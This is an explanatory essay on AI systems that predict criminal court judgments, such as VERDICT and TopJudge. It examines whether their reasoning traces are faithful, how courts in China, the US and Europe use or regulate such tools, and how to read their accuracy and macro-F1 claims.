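# AI legal judgment prediction in court: checking its reasoning, its law and its human review

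## What these systems predict and what it means to review them

Legal judgment prediction is the task of predicting a court's decision from a description of the case. In criminal law, a program reads a written description of the facts and predicts the applicable statute article, the charge and the sentence. Much of the recent research uses Chinese judgments, which the Supreme People's Court publishes online in the millions. Researchers intend these systems for members of the public who do not know legal terms and for professionals, including judges, who want a quick reference.

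Newer systems also write out their reasoning. In *VERDICT*, Liao, Qin and colleagues (2026) present one that they claim provides "legally grounded, reviewable reasoning". A court considering such a tool needs to know what it would be reviewing, because "reviewable" can mean at least three different things.

### One theft, three outputs

*Legal Judgment Prediction via Topological Learning* (Zhong, Guo and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the task with a simple theft case. Early on 24 July 2017, a defendant stole 8,500 yuan in cash and clothes worth 574.2 yuan from a shop in Beijing. The system takes these facts as input and outputs the relevant law (Article 264 of the Criminal Law), the charge (theft) and the sentence (six months' imprisonment). Liao and colleagues write such a system as a function from the text of the facts to a triple (a, c, t), where a is the articles, c the charges and t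 the prison term.

Predicting the article and the charge means deciding which legal definitions the facts meet. Article 264, for example, applies to whoever steals a relatively large amount of property or steals repeatedly. Liao and colleagues give a harder example, in which a man drinking at a public barbecue stall took offence when a stranger looked at him and beat the stranger with a beer bottle, causing a minor injury. Judged by the injury alone, this is intentional injury under Article 234. The correct answer in their dataset is Article 293, picking quarrels and provoking trouble, because the man was venting his anger in a public place. Lawyers could dispute that answer, but they would be arguing about whether the facts fit a definition, and each side could cite the words of a statute.

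The six-month sentence is a quantity, which makes it different in kind from a classification. For a theft of this size, Article 264 allows up to three years' imprisonment, criminal detention, or public surveillance. The definition of theft does not determine whether the term should be six months or eight. The court decides that by weighing the circumstances, so a prediction of eight months would differ from this court's decision without being an error of law. Researchers usually turn the quantity back into a classification by grouping prison terms into bands (Zhong and colleagues use eleven), which makes scoring easier but hides the difference in kind.

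*The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) examines how much such outcomes depend on the judge, using 18,937 French appeal court rulings on where a child should live after the parents separate. The Civil Code lists factors a judge may consider in these cases but gives them no weights. Some of the models learned from a single judge's past rulings, and a general model learned from those of many judges. The best single-judge models reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed and false predictions) of 92.85%, against 82.63% for the general model, which had 20 to 100 times more rulings to learn from. The patterns did not transfer from one judge to another. Picking the best of many single-judge models makes their advantage look larger, and findings about custody may not carry over to sentencing. Still, the result is what one would expect if the facts and the law together leave the outcome open.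 In that case, a single predicted figure describes the habits of a group of judges more than it describes the law.

The facts given to these systems also come from the court. *CAIL2018* (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely used dataset built from finished judgments. The section describing the facts became the input, and a program extracted the article, charge and term from the section giving the result. The dataset includes only cases with a single defendant and leaves out charges and articles that appeared fewer than 30 times. The input is therefore an orderly account that a court wrote for its judgment, rather than the case file a judge has before deciding.

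*Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021) likewise uses the facts and leaves out the court's legal considerations. A model would probably predict better with the considerations, but it would be far less useful, because judges and clerks have done most of their work by the time those are written. Other studies have been less careful. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) reports that Medvedeva and Mcbride reviewed 171 papers that claim to predict court decisions and found that only 12 did so. Some of the others gave the model the text of the final judgment, including the verdict.

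### From Holmes to written reasons

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Holmes defined law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact" and expected the future of its study to belong to "the man of statistics and the master of economics". He was describing what a lawyer does for a client who wants to stay out of trouble, and an accurate forecast is enough for that client. A judge needs more, because the decision that the tool forecasts is the judge's own, and knowing what courts usually do does not establish that they have been doing it correctly. *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* (Eliot, 2020) also mentions a risk of circularity, in which courts may come to choose an outcome merely because someone predicted it.

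Eliot traces the statistical work back to Kort, who in 1957 derived numerical values for the facts of some decided US Supreme Court cases and used them to predict the rest. Kort deliberately ignored the Court's stated reasoning. In 1963 Nagel compared three statistical methods on 149 civil liberties cases. These methods needed a person to decide in advance which features of a case mattered. Text classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples which patterns of words go with which result, removed much of that work. Aletras and colleagues applied the technique to the European Court of Human Rights in 2016.

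Neural networks, which learn their own features from the text, came next. *Overview of CAIL2018* (2018) describes a model by Luo and colleagues that compares the facts with relevant statute articles while predicting the charge, and another by Jiang and colleagues that extracts passages of the facts as a rationale. Zhong and colleagues then built TopJudge, which predicts the article, charge and penalty in a fixed order and passes each result on to the next step. They say a civil-law judge works the same way, settling the relevant article first, deriving the charge from it and then fixing the penalty. They argue that this order makes the model "interpretable and reliable".

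None of this yet produced reasons in the form a court gives. Some researchers moved towards this by training systems to generate the "court's view", the part of a Chinese judgment that sets out the grounds. *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (2022) describes a collection of 66,904 civil cases made for this purpose, in which annotators separated the claim, the facts and the court's view. Language models later made fluent legal prose easy to produce.

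### How a current system works

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue the text it receives. When it receives a prompt made up of an instruction and the facts of a case, it will produce an article number and a paragraph of explanation. It can also produce a confidently worded paragraph with no legal basis, an error engineers call hallucination.

VERDICT consists of several language models in sequence. Each has its own prompt, labeled with a court title that has no legal meaning. The "clerk" lists the key facts, the "assistant" finds statutes, and the "case-handling judge" drafts an opinion. The "supervisor" then approves the draft or sends it back, and the "presiding judge" issues the final article, charge and term.

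The assistant's step uses retrieval, which means searching a library of documents and adding the results to the prompt. The model can then work from the text of the statute and does not have to rely on what it learned in training. The search converts the facts and each article into lists of numbers and selects the articles whose numbers are closest to those of the facts. The assistant then ranks these articles and keeps about five. It can also go beyond the library, because the prompt includes an instruction to use its own knowledge if the retrieved articles look insufficient.

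Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on examples of one task, which changes its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Liao and colleagues fine-tuned a publicly available model with 7 billion parameters to act as the case-handling judge. They trained it first on sample answers that matched the recorded judgment, then on pairs of wrong and corrected answers. The other roles use a larger general-purpose model that they did not fine-tune.

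Researchers compare systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of cases with known answers. Xiao and colleagues randomly split their 2,676,075 cases into 1,710,856 for training and 965,219 for testing. The known answer for each case is the court's decision, so a high score means agreement with the courts. If the courts were wrong about some class of case, a system that repeated the mistake would score well on it.

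### Two neighbours that are easily confused with it

Much of the public argument about algorithms in criminal courts concerns risk scores such as COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, which American judges see when they decide on bail, sentence or parole. Risk scores differ from legal judgment prediction in both their technology and what they predict. A risk score estimates whether a person will be rearrested, fail to appear in court or receive a new conviction (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026, *Man and Machine*). Most are fairly simple statistical formulas that use a few recorded items, such as age and criminal history.

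A risk score predicts what a defendant may do, and later events provide a fairly clear but imperfect check. A predicted judgment can be checked only against another court's decision, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi observe that the legal correctness of an opinion is intrinsically difficult to measure. A court can therefore learn almost nothing about how well VERDICT predicts a charge from findings about how well COMPAS predicts rearrest. Studies of how judges respond to risk scores are more relevant, because in both settings a decision-maker receives advice from a machine.

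Courts also use, or consider using, software that searches case law, summarises files, transcribes hearings or assembles documents. Such a tool can mislead a judge badly, for instance with a false citation, but it need not propose a result. In practice, a tool predicts the outcome if its output includes an answer to the question the judge has to decide. The two kinds of software overlap. VERDICT contains a search step and a drafting step, and a drafting assistant that receives the facts and returns a complete judgment has predicted the outcome, even if its vendor doesn't call it a prediction tool. *Vichara* (2026), a system for Indian appeals, reduces the outcome to a single digit, which is 1 if the court fully or partly granted what the appellant sought and 0 if it did not.

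### Three meanings of "reviewable"

In the barbecue case, VERDICT's first draft chose Article 234 because of the injury. The supervisor model rejected the draft with the comment that the place was public and the motive was provocation, and the system switched to Article 293. A judge can read that exchange and agree or disagree with it on legal grounds. This readability is valuable because a bare "293" would give the judge no reasoning to assess.

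A readable explanation may have had nothing to do with the result. Faithfulness is the degree to which a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a system produces on the way to its prediction, reflects what produced that prediction. The supervisor's comment may state what led the system to predict Article 293, or the cause may be another detail in the facts that the comment never mentions. Reading the comment more closely will not reveal which. As Holmes said of lawyers, "You can give any conclusion a logical form." In *Vichara*, one prompt obtains the digit and a separate prompt asks for a structured legal explanation of the predicted decision, including a logical application of law to facts, so a mistaken digit would get an explanation under the same headings.

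TopJudge, by contrast, is designed to use its result for the article when calculating the charge, so to that extent its stated order matches the order of calculation. But it gives no written explanation of why Article 264 applies. Readable reasons help least with the prison term, because a paragraph about the amount stolen would fit a term of five months as well as one of nine.

Lawyers would think first of the remaining meaning of "reviewable", which is contestability. A decision is contestable if a party or a higher court can test it and have it overturned. This depends on things outside the text. The party has to know that a tool played a part and needs some way to show that it went wrong in this case.

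A court's duty to give reasons is related to contestability. *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Pavli and Krenc* (2022) discusses that duty in a European Court of Human Rights case from Cyprus. The Cypriot Supreme Court had split evenly on a criminal appeal, and under a Cypriot statute a tie goes against the party with the burden of proof. Although anyone could follow how the result came about, the two judges found a breach of Article 6 § 1 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires judgments to give sufficient reasons, because the Cypriot court had not explained the tie or reached a clear conclusion on the appeal itself. They were in the minority, so the case does not show that reasoning this thin is unlawful. But the majority and the dissenters both accepted that the requirement exists and disagreed over whether the Cypriot court had met it.

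The losing party can use a judge's reasons to identify the finding, or the reading of a statute, on which the result rests. The party can then challenge that ground on appeal, and the appeal court can set the decision aside if it finds the ground bad. This works only if the result actually depends on the stated ground. If a judge adopts a prediction along with an explanation that played no part in producing it, an appellant who refutes the explanation has not challenged the prediction's actual basis, and the system might well return the same prediction with a different explanation.

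Judges' stated reasons may also differ from what led them to a decision. Holmes thought that behind the logic of a judicial opinion lay a judgment of relative worth, "often an inarticulate and unconscious judgment", and no appeal court inspects a judge's mind. But a judge signs the reasons and answers for them, and if they fail on appeal, the decision can fall with them, whatever the judge privately thought. A judge who works through the case and arrives at independent reasons meets the duty even if the tool's trace does not reflect how it reached its prediction. The problem arises when the judge treats the trace as evidence that the prediction is sound, because a trace that did not produce the prediction is poor evidence of that. Liao and colleagues write that human judges must remain the final safeguard, but a judge who has only the system's text can check whether the argument is good law,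 not whether the system used it to make the prediction.

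## Deciding what a prediction may be used for in court

How much a predicted sentence matters depends on who sees it and when. A prediction of eight months for a theft may go into a table about last year's cases, or it may appear on the judge's screen before the hearing. If the tool's written reasons had nothing to do with the number, showing the prediction to the judge could do much more harm than including it in the table. A court therefore has to decide how it will use the prediction before it can say how good the tool must be.

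### Five uses, from least to most influence

The lowest-risk use is statistics for court managers. The court runs the tool over closed cases and compares its predictions with the sentences judges gave, courthouse by courthouse. No prediction reaches a pending case, and one bad prediction among hundreds hardly changes an average. If one courthouse's sentences are well above the predictions year after year, defendants there may be getting harsher treatment, which would be hard to notice from reading judgments one at a time, or the courthouse may be handling more serious thefts. The comparison can also miss harshness, because these systems work from the facts as the court wrote them up. If a judge habitually describes defendants in harsh terms, the system may predict harsh sentences, which would make the judge's own sentences look normal.

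A check after the judge has decided has more influence. The judge enters a provisional sentence before the software shows its prediction. If the two are far apart, the software warns the judge, who can go back to the file and may find a previous conviction that everyone had missed. The main advantage is that the judge has already worked through the case unaided. But the check is useful only if the judge can still change the sentence, and the judge may then move it towards the prediction just to clear the warning.

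The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025) describes a platform at the High People's Court of Jiangsu province that calculates a "deviance ratio" from the predicted and actual sentences and issues a warning when the ratio exceeds a fixed threshold. If the ratio is the difference divided by the prediction, it is 50% for a sentence of three months against a predicted two, and also for nine years against a predicted six. The platform would then issue a warning in both cases or in neither, although the first sentence is one month longer than predicted and the second is three years longer.

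The effect of a warning also depends on who sees it. A warning that only the judge sees is a prompt to reread the file, but if the court's president sees it too, the judge may find it safer to give the expected sentence. A shared warning could therefore put more pressure on a judge than a suggestion that the judge alone sees and can ignore, so the order of uses given here is only rough.

A suggestion shown before the decision can help the judge make it, especially if the judge is new to an offence. The Oxford Institute describes Chinese software for drunk-driving cases that displays the average sentence in similar past cases after the judge selects factors such as the blood alcohol level and the damage caused. The judge may then reason with that number in mind and not check it enough (automation bias). Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges*, an adaptation of guidelines by Judge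 Herbert Dixon and colleagues, warns of another risk, that a judge who takes advice from AI may rely on outside information "that the parties have not had an opportunity to address or rebut".

When the tool drafts a judgment, it supplies both the result and the reasons, in the form a court would use. Short of full automation, this could save the most time, but it also leaves the judge the least to decide, because the judge is editing an argument that already leads to a fixed result. If a judge instead tells the program to dismiss a claim because the limitation period has expired, the judge has made the decision and the program only helps write it up.

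An automatic decision takes effect without a judge's approval. For an undisputed debt with clear paperwork, both sides might prefer a quick decision, provided that either can still go to a judge. In a criminal case, the objection to automatic decisions is overwhelming, because no person has exercised judgment about the defendant or can answer for the reasons.

Courts can gradually extend a tool from one use to another. The Shanghai High People's Court describes such a change in a tender, *上海“数字法院”（二期）-数助办案子系统建设项目采购需求*. The city's "digital court" started in 2023 by flagging flaws in cases for trial supervisors, and the court now wants it to also give judges prompts and assistance while they handle cases. A court that approves a tool for one use should put that use in writing, so that any change needs a new decision.

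### What courts use now

Judges in the United States report using AI mostly for research. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a survey to a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. Just over 60% had used at least one of twelve listed tools in their judicial work, and 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The tools were general chatbots such as ChatGPT and legal products such as Westlaw's AI research tool. Of the 110 judges who answered a question about purposes, 30.0% used AI for legal research and 15.5% to review documents. Only 1.8% used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. For decisions themselves, 4.5% said they used AI to "inform decisions" and 1.8% to "make decisions".

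Those percentages are five judges and two judges. The questionnaire did not explain either phrase, so a judge who read an AI summary of the case law before ruling could fairly have ticked "inform decisions". The answers do not show that any of the seven ticks meant asking for a predicted outcome. The survey is also weak evidence that nobody asks for one. Fifteen judges who said they did not use AI in their work had earlier reported using one of the tools, and some judges did not know what their clerks were doing. Jaitley and colleagues also point out that judges' comfort with revealing their AI use may have affected their willingness to reply.

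Interviews give a better idea of how judges divide the work between themselves and AI. In *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who co-wrote the survey, told Wu that he uploads court filings to get a chronology that might take his clerks up to an hour. He sometimes has AI draft a ruling, but only after he has decided. Two state judges also told Wu that they decide first. One of them, Christopher Patterson in Florida, added that when his court asks a tool to analyse the law on the parties' filings, it may answer that a claim is or is not good law. If the motion depends on that question, the tool has proposed the result, even though everyone involved would call the task research.

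European courts report a similar pattern. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body, surveyed its network in October 2025, and 33 of 43 states answered. According to its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), 46% of respondents confirmed that courts used generative AI, mostly for summaries and editing. None mentioned using it to estimate legal outcomes in numbers. The question covered only generative AI, so it would not have picked up older statistical programs. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United States of America* (2025) describes American courts using such programs before trial and at sentencing, but these are risk scores such as COMPAS, which estimate what a defendant may do.

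Chinese courts, by contrast, have used software to suggest sentences for years. The Oxford Institute traces the practice to 2006, when a district court in Shandong province introduced a sentencing program. Shanghai's High People's Court developed its 206 System with the company iFlyTek. The system checks whether the required evidence is in the file and learns from past cases to recommend sentences. Several other provinces have adopted similar iFlyTek systems. Another program, Xiao Baogong, suggests penalties to prosecutors and judges, who may reject them.

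If a prosecutor uses Xiao Baogong to recommend a sentence and the judge then uses it to check that recommendation, their agreement does not independently confirm the sentence.

It is much harder to find out how often Chinese judges see these suggestions, let alone follow them. The Oxford Institute says there is still limited detail on where Xiao Baogong operates and in what kinds of case. In *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, Chen reports the Supreme People's Court's claim that AI has a role in every verdict. But the court was describing a "smart court" network that also connects judges to police and government databases, so a "role" could mean only a database search.

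### What binds a court and what only advises it

Most documents on this subject advise courts without binding them. The main exception is the EU AI Act, which is law throughout the European Union. As CEPEJ summarises it, the Act's high-risk class includes systems meant to help judges establish the facts, research the law or apply it to a particular case. A program that reads the facts and returns a statute article and a charge fits that description closely. The Act allows such systems if they meet conditions that include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The high-risk class also covers legal research tools, so it does not separate research from prediction. Statistics on closed cases arguably fall outside it, because they do not help judges apply the law.

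The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include the courts. The Act also bans certain systems that predict criminal offences. That ban concerns what a person may do in future, so it does not cover a program that predicts how a court will deal with an offence already charged.

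The CEPEJ guidelines are advisory, but they are stricter than the Act on prison sentences. Matters that involve depriving someone of liberty require "full human judicial intervention", with generative AI limited to technical support. On a plain reading, that excludes an AI-suggested prison term. A later paragraph makes this less clear because it calls for human-readable explanations of AI recommendations that affect liberty, which implies that a court might receive such recommendations. A criminal court that wants to stay within the guidelines would be safer following the stricter passage.

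CEPEJ also tries to protect judges from pressure. Under its guidelines, an AI system's output never binds a judge, who may opt out of receiving suggestions and need not justify departing from them. A sentence-deviation warning would conflict with this if the judge had to explain the difference. For more advanced uses, including draft decisions in highly standardised cases, CEPEJ proposes pilot projects in areas such as payment orders and small claims where all the evidence is in documents. A person must still approve every output, and the guidelines prohibit total automation.

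The guidelines define generative AI by contrast with systems that only classify or predict, so they seem not to cover TopJudge, which returns an article of law, a charge and a penalty without any prose. This gap matters because a predicted penalty of "six months" would influence a judge in much the same way as generated text. The AI Act does not depend on the distinction between generative and predictive systems.

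The American guidelines for judges that Texas Bar Practice adapted hold judges solely responsible for their decisions. They do not forbid judges to consult tools that bear on pretrial release or the consequences of a conviction, but they call for "great caution" with them. They also consider it critically important how developers trained such a tool and tested it for validity, reliability and bias.

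The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), which supports American state courts, sorts uses of AI into four risk tiers. It developed them with the Thomson Reuters Institute (TRI), whose parent company sells AI research tools to courts. The TRI/NCSC AI Policy Consortium's *Principles and Practices for Using AI Responsibly and Effectively in Courts* (2025), the original version, places any use of AI to predict risk or recidivism in pretrial release, sentencing or other legal decisions in the "high" tier. The R Street Institute, a think tank, lists "sentencing recommendations" under that tier, but those words are not in the original. Predicting that a defendant will reoffend is also different from predicting the sentence.

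A second document, *Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools in Legal Practice* (AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts, 2025), settled the point in August 2025. It rates tools that assist judges by "suggesting litigation outcomes" as high risk, so a person must actively review the output and make the final decision. It also rates drafting substantive judicial opinions as high risk, whereas the February version rated drafting an opinion as "moderate". The NCSC's *Principles & practices for AI use in courts*, a web summary of the February version, still rates it as "moderate", so a court that relied on the summary would review a draft judgment less strictly than the newer guidance advises.

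Automated decisions about incarceration belong to the top tier, "unacceptable". The August document adds to that tier cases where even a first draft or assessment could improperly influence the final decision, "even if subconsciously". A predicted sentence could easily do that if the judge sees it before deciding. Whether such a prediction is high risk or unacceptable therefore depends on how judges react to it, which a court cannot learn from the guidance.

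The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) set China's policy. AI may never decide in the judge's place, its results are for reference only, and every user may decline or stop using it. The policy also directs courts to support software that warns of deviations in how judges apply adjudicative standards, and it lists litigation prediction among services for resolving disputes. AI results may also be used as a reference in the supervision of judges. A judge who declines an AI suggestion may therefore still face a warning about the sentence afterwards.

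The Oxford Institute describes the opinion as a policy guideline that courts cannot enforce as a regulation, though general rules on judges' conduct could apply to misuse. China's top judge, Zhang Jun, has since been more cautious. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that he warned the national legislature in his March work report that relying on algorithms could compromise judicial fairness.

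Kerala, a state in southern India, has a much stricter policy. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* quotes it as saying that AI tools may not be used "to arrive at any findings, reliefs, order or judgement under any circumstances". Many other guidelines only forbid judges to delegate the decision. Hong Kong's, for instance, allow judges to use generative AI for support as long as they decide independently and personally. A rule against delegation lets a judge look at a predicted sentence before deciding, but a judge in Kerala who uses the prediction in reaching a sentence is arguably already in breach.

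Australia has examples of both approaches. New South Wales bars its judges from using generative AI to formulate reasons or to analyse evidence before giving those reasons, while the Commission recommends that Victoria prohibit AI for judicial decision-making but not for supportive uses. In January 2026, the California Senate passed SB 574, a bill that would make the rule against delegation a statute. Even as a statute, such a rule would not settle how much a judge may rely on a suggestion before in effect delegating the decision.

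### Whether a forecast belongs in adjudication at all

The best argument for prediction is that it draws on thousands of judgments to put the usual outcome into a form people can examine. Outcomes already vary with the judge, as Zambrano's French custody rulings suggest. A defendant who gets nine months where the next court would have given six has a real grievance but can hardly ever prove it, because nobody has compared similar cases. Judges have a rough idea of the usual outcome from their own cases and from what colleagues tell them, and they would still have it if the tool were banned.

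Courts are also short of time. Chinese courts accepted 37.486 million trial and enforcement cases in 2025, 10.8% more than the year before, and concluded 36.2 million, according to the Supreme People's Court's annual work report, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026). The R Street Institute, which favours wider use of AI in courts, reports that 68% of American state courts had staff shortages in the past year and that such shortages keep people in pretrial detention for longer. For those people, a careful decision that comes months late may be no better than a quicker one made with some help from software.

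The opposing argument is that what most courts would do is not a reason for giving a particular defendant that sentence. If a defendant asks why he got eight months and the judge replies that most courts would have given the same, the judge has told him what usually happens to people like him, but not why he should serve that term. Within the range that Article 264 allows, the court has to weigh the circumstances. If the defendant stole to pay for a child's medicine, and few past judgments mention anything similar, the prediction may barely reflect that fact, even though the judge might consider it the most important one in the case.

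Supporters of prediction rightly reply that treating like cases alike is itself a legal value, and that where a statute leaves a range, the sentences other people received can be part of the argument for this one. A judge might give as a reason that forty people who stole about as much in much the same way got between six and eight months, and the defendant could contest it by showing that his case is different. But that reason consists of the forty cases and their similarities to his, and a bare prediction of eight months includes neither. A search tool that found the forty judgments and let both sides argue about them would do more for equal treatment than the prediction would.

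The reply also assumes that the earlier sentences were right. A model trained on them can show that one judge sentences differently from the rest. But if courts everywhere have been too hard on petty thieves, a judge who corrects the mistake will look like the one at fault.

The argument that predictions save time has a different weakness, because working out the charge and the sentence is how a judge decides the case. A judge who does all of that independently before looking at a prediction saves no time, so a large time saving probably means the judge skipped some of the work.

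Most of the reported time savings come from other kinds of software. The Oxford Institute reports that a court in Hainan produces judgments in less than half the time with a system that extracts facts and helps with drafting. AsiaNews' *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent* credits AI with a jump in the number of cases the city's courts handled in 2025, but the higher total does not show which tool, if any, caused it. Neither figure isolates the effect of predicting a sentence.

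The case for equal treatment is therefore strongest when predictions are used for statistics or to check a decision already made, because the forecast is then least likely to become the judge's reason. Saving time would require giving the judge a suggestion or a draft, and the objection is strongest for those uses. A criminal court worried about uneven sentences can look for them without showing a prediction to any judge who has not yet decided. If the court's problem is delay, chronologies and file summaries are a better place to start, because a judge can check them against the file and they leave the sentence for the judge to decide.

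## Reading an accuracy claim

Once a court has decided what it will use a prediction for, it needs to know how often the prediction will be wrong. Developers usually report accuracy as a percentage. Liao and colleagues tested VERDICT on 8,199 Chinese criminal cases decided after 1 January 2025. It matched the court's statute article in 90.56% of cases, the charge in 85.84% and the band of prison terms in 45.68%. It scored higher on all three measures than the nine other systems they tested on the same cases.

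In 1,000 such cases, VERDICT would differ from the court on the article in about 94, on the charge in about 142 and on the prison-term band in about 543. Liao and colleagues score each output separately and do not report how many cases matched on all three. All three would match in at most 457 cases, because the band matches in only that many, and in at least 221, which is the number left if no case has more than one mismatch. So at least one output would differ from the court's decision in more than half of the cases.

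A vendor could truthfully quote a higher number from the same test. In 96.26% of the cases, the article the court applied was one of VERDICT's top two candidates. This figure is a fair measure for a search tool that gives the judge a list, but not for a tool that puts a single article into a draft judgment.

### Agreement with courts and correctness

All of these percentages measure agreement with courts. If a panel of experienced judges re-examined 1,000 of the cases, they might conclude that the court had chosen the wrong charge in 30. If VERDICT's 858 matches included all 30 mistakes, it would have been right 828 times. If it had instead found the right charge in all 30, it would have been right 888 times. Its published accuracy would be the same either way. Liao and colleagues carried out no such review, and they do not mention removing judgments that a higher court later overturned.

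The law allows a range of prison terms, so even an excellent tool could not match every recorded sentence. VERDICT's 45.68% would be impressive if two judges with the same file chose the same band 50% of the time, but poor if they did so 90% of the time. A court could measure this agreement by giving several judges the same files. Liao and colleagues compare VERDICT only with other programs.

### What a band hides

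VERDICT's last step produces a number of months, or a life or death sentence, and the researchers then sort the answers into bands. Their paper mentions eleven bands in some places and ten in another, and it never lists their limits. If one band ran from one year to two, a prediction of 13 months would count as correct for a sentence of 23 months, despite the ten-month difference, while a prediction of 11 months would count as wrong for a sentence of 13.

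Accuracy also counts every mismatch equally, so the 543 mismatches could mostly be small errors, or many could be wrong by years. VERDICT already predicts sentences in months, so its developers could easily have reported the average difference from the court's sentence.

*JPO* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training similar systems, scores predictions by the size of the error instead. If the court's sentence is s and the prediction is p, the score is exp(−3 × |p − s| / s). An exact match scores 1. For a six-month sentence, a prediction of seven months scores 0.61 and a prediction of eight scores 0.37. Its best trained model averages 0.551 on recent cases. An error of 20% in every case would produce about that average. Because the score falls more slowly as the error grows, the true average error must be at least about 20%.

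Like a percentage-based deviation warning, this formula can give the same score to an error of weeks and an error of years. A court that wants to know how much a mistake would affect a defendant should ask for errors in months, reported separately for short and long sentences.

### Accuracy and macro-F1

A tool's accuracy can look good even if it fails on every unusual case. If 950 of 1,000 cases are theft and 50 are fraud, a program that always answers "theft" is 95% accurate but misses every fraud.

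Macro-F1 reveals this failure because it averages the F1 scores for all charges, giving each charge equal weight. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For theft, precision is the share of the program's "theft" answers that were right, and recall is the share of actual thefts that it found. The always-theft program has an F1 of 97.4% for theft and 0% for fraud, so its macro-F1 is 48.7%.

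Accuracy and macro-F1 can rank systems differently. In Liao and colleagues' test, AutoGen, a general framework for making several language models work together, matched the court's charge in 77.99% of cases, ahead of TopJudge at 72.19%. But its macro-F1 was only 45.79%, against TopJudge's 70.53%. A court that hears mostly common offences might still prefer AutoGen, but one that hears many unusual offences should not.

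VERDICT's macro-F1 on the same cases is 87.94% for articles and 80.66% for charges, fairly close to its accuracy. For prison terms it is 29.32%, well below the 45.68% accuracy, so VERDICT does much worse on some bands than on the most common ones. If the weak bands are the long sentences, the tool is least reliable where a mistake matters most, but the paper does not give the results for each band that would show whether they are.

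It also does not report the score of a program that always predicts the most common band. If 40% of the sentences fell in one band, that program would be right 40% of the time without reading any cases, and VERDICT's 45.68% would be a small improvement.

Macro-F1 gives a charge with five test cases the same weight as one with 2,000. The 2025 set contains 73 charges. If a few common offences make up most of the set, luck in a handful of cases involving rarer charges could noticeably change the average.

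VERDICT has two different reported macro-F1 scores for predicting prison terms on the older 2018 benchmark. The main comparison gives 34.08%, the best of the eleven systems listed. A later table, which compares the full system with versions that have parts removed, gives it 29.08%. Accuracy is 39.76% in both tables, so one of the macro-F1 scores is probably a typing error. A score of 29.08% would place VERDICT behind nine of its ten rivals, so a court that relied on the claim of best performance would need the developers to confirm which score is right.

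### What the 2025 cases can show about new cases

A model may score well on old cases because it saw those judgments during training. Liao and colleagues used cases from 2025 to rule this out, since they say the language models in VERDICT had finished training before then. This time split is a strength because a random split of old cases would not offer the same protection.

The 2025 test set includes only articles and charges that also appear in the 2018 benchmark, so it cannot include prosecutions for offences created after the benchmark's cases, even if courts now hear such prosecutions every week. It has 67 articles and 73 charges, against 99 and 115 in the benchmark. Kang and colleagues collected judgments from 2024 to 2026 without matching them to the older list, and their set covers 176 articles and 192 charges. Their set is also much larger, so it would contain more rare offences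 anyway, and the difference does not show how many offences the filter removed. Still, a court cannot assume that VERDICT's 90.56% accuracy applies to all current criminal law.

VERDICT did better on newer cases than on older ones, and so did a version that used a small language model without legal fine-tuning for every role. This suggests that the newer cases were not harder.

| System | Article accuracy, 2018 benchmark | Article accuracy, 2025 cases | Change (points) |
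|---|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | 85.35% | 90.56% | +5.21 |
| VERDICT's roles, small model without fine-tuning | 73.04% | 82.12% | +9.08 |
| PLJP, which retrieves similar past cases | 83.21% | 86.30% | +3.09 |
| NeurJudge | 78.74% | 73.69% | −5.05 |
| TopJudge | 78.60% | 71.30% | −7.30 |

The small model had no legal fine-tuning, so its gain cannot come from that. The 2025 cases may be easier for language models, because they involve fewer different articles and their fact descriptions are longer, averaging 332 words against 289. The mix of prison terms also seems to have changed. All six older systems that Liao and colleagues ran on both sets predicted prison terms with higher accuracy but lower macro-F1 on the 2025 cases, which is the expected result if more of the 2025 terms fell into common bands.

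NeurJudge and TopJudge lost accuracy in predicting law articles, which could mean that they depend more on patterns in older judgments. The contrast with VERDICT may be evidence of VERDICT's robustness, as Liao and colleagues argue, but the two sets of cases differ in content as well as date, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of time. A fairer comparison would rescore VERDICT on the 2018 cases, using only the articles and charges that appear in both sets and giving each the same weight in both.

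VERDICT saves a finished case to its memory only if its prediction matched the court's decision, so it needs that decision before it can save the case. Liao and colleagues call the 2025 cases strictly unseen, but they do not say whether they turned off saving during the test. If they left it on, later predictions could draw on the court's decisions in earlier test cases. A court could also run a tool this way, but only if it kept adding its own judgments.

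### Facts written by a judge who knew the result

Even with a perfect time split, the model would still read facts from a finished judgment. In the barbecue case, the description mentions a public place, a trivial provocation and a man venting his anger, the facts a judge would need to convict him of picking quarrels. The file might also have contained testimony about an earlier argument between the two men. If the judge disbelieved the witness, the judgment might never mention that testimony, and the model would receive a version of the facts in which the judge had already resolved the dispute.

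A judge knows the conclusion when choosing which facts to include in a judgment, so the selection is a clue to the result. This is true even if the judge slanted nothing, because a good judgment sets out the facts that support its conclusion and leaves out those that turned out not to matter.

*LegalReasoner* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes out its reasoning and checks each step. The paper reports 80.27% agreement with the court on Hong Kong cases, so the system would differ from the court in about 197 of 1,000 cases. The underlying language model, fine-tuned for the same task, reached 72.37%, and the best off-the-shelf model, OpenAI's o1, reached 77.15%.

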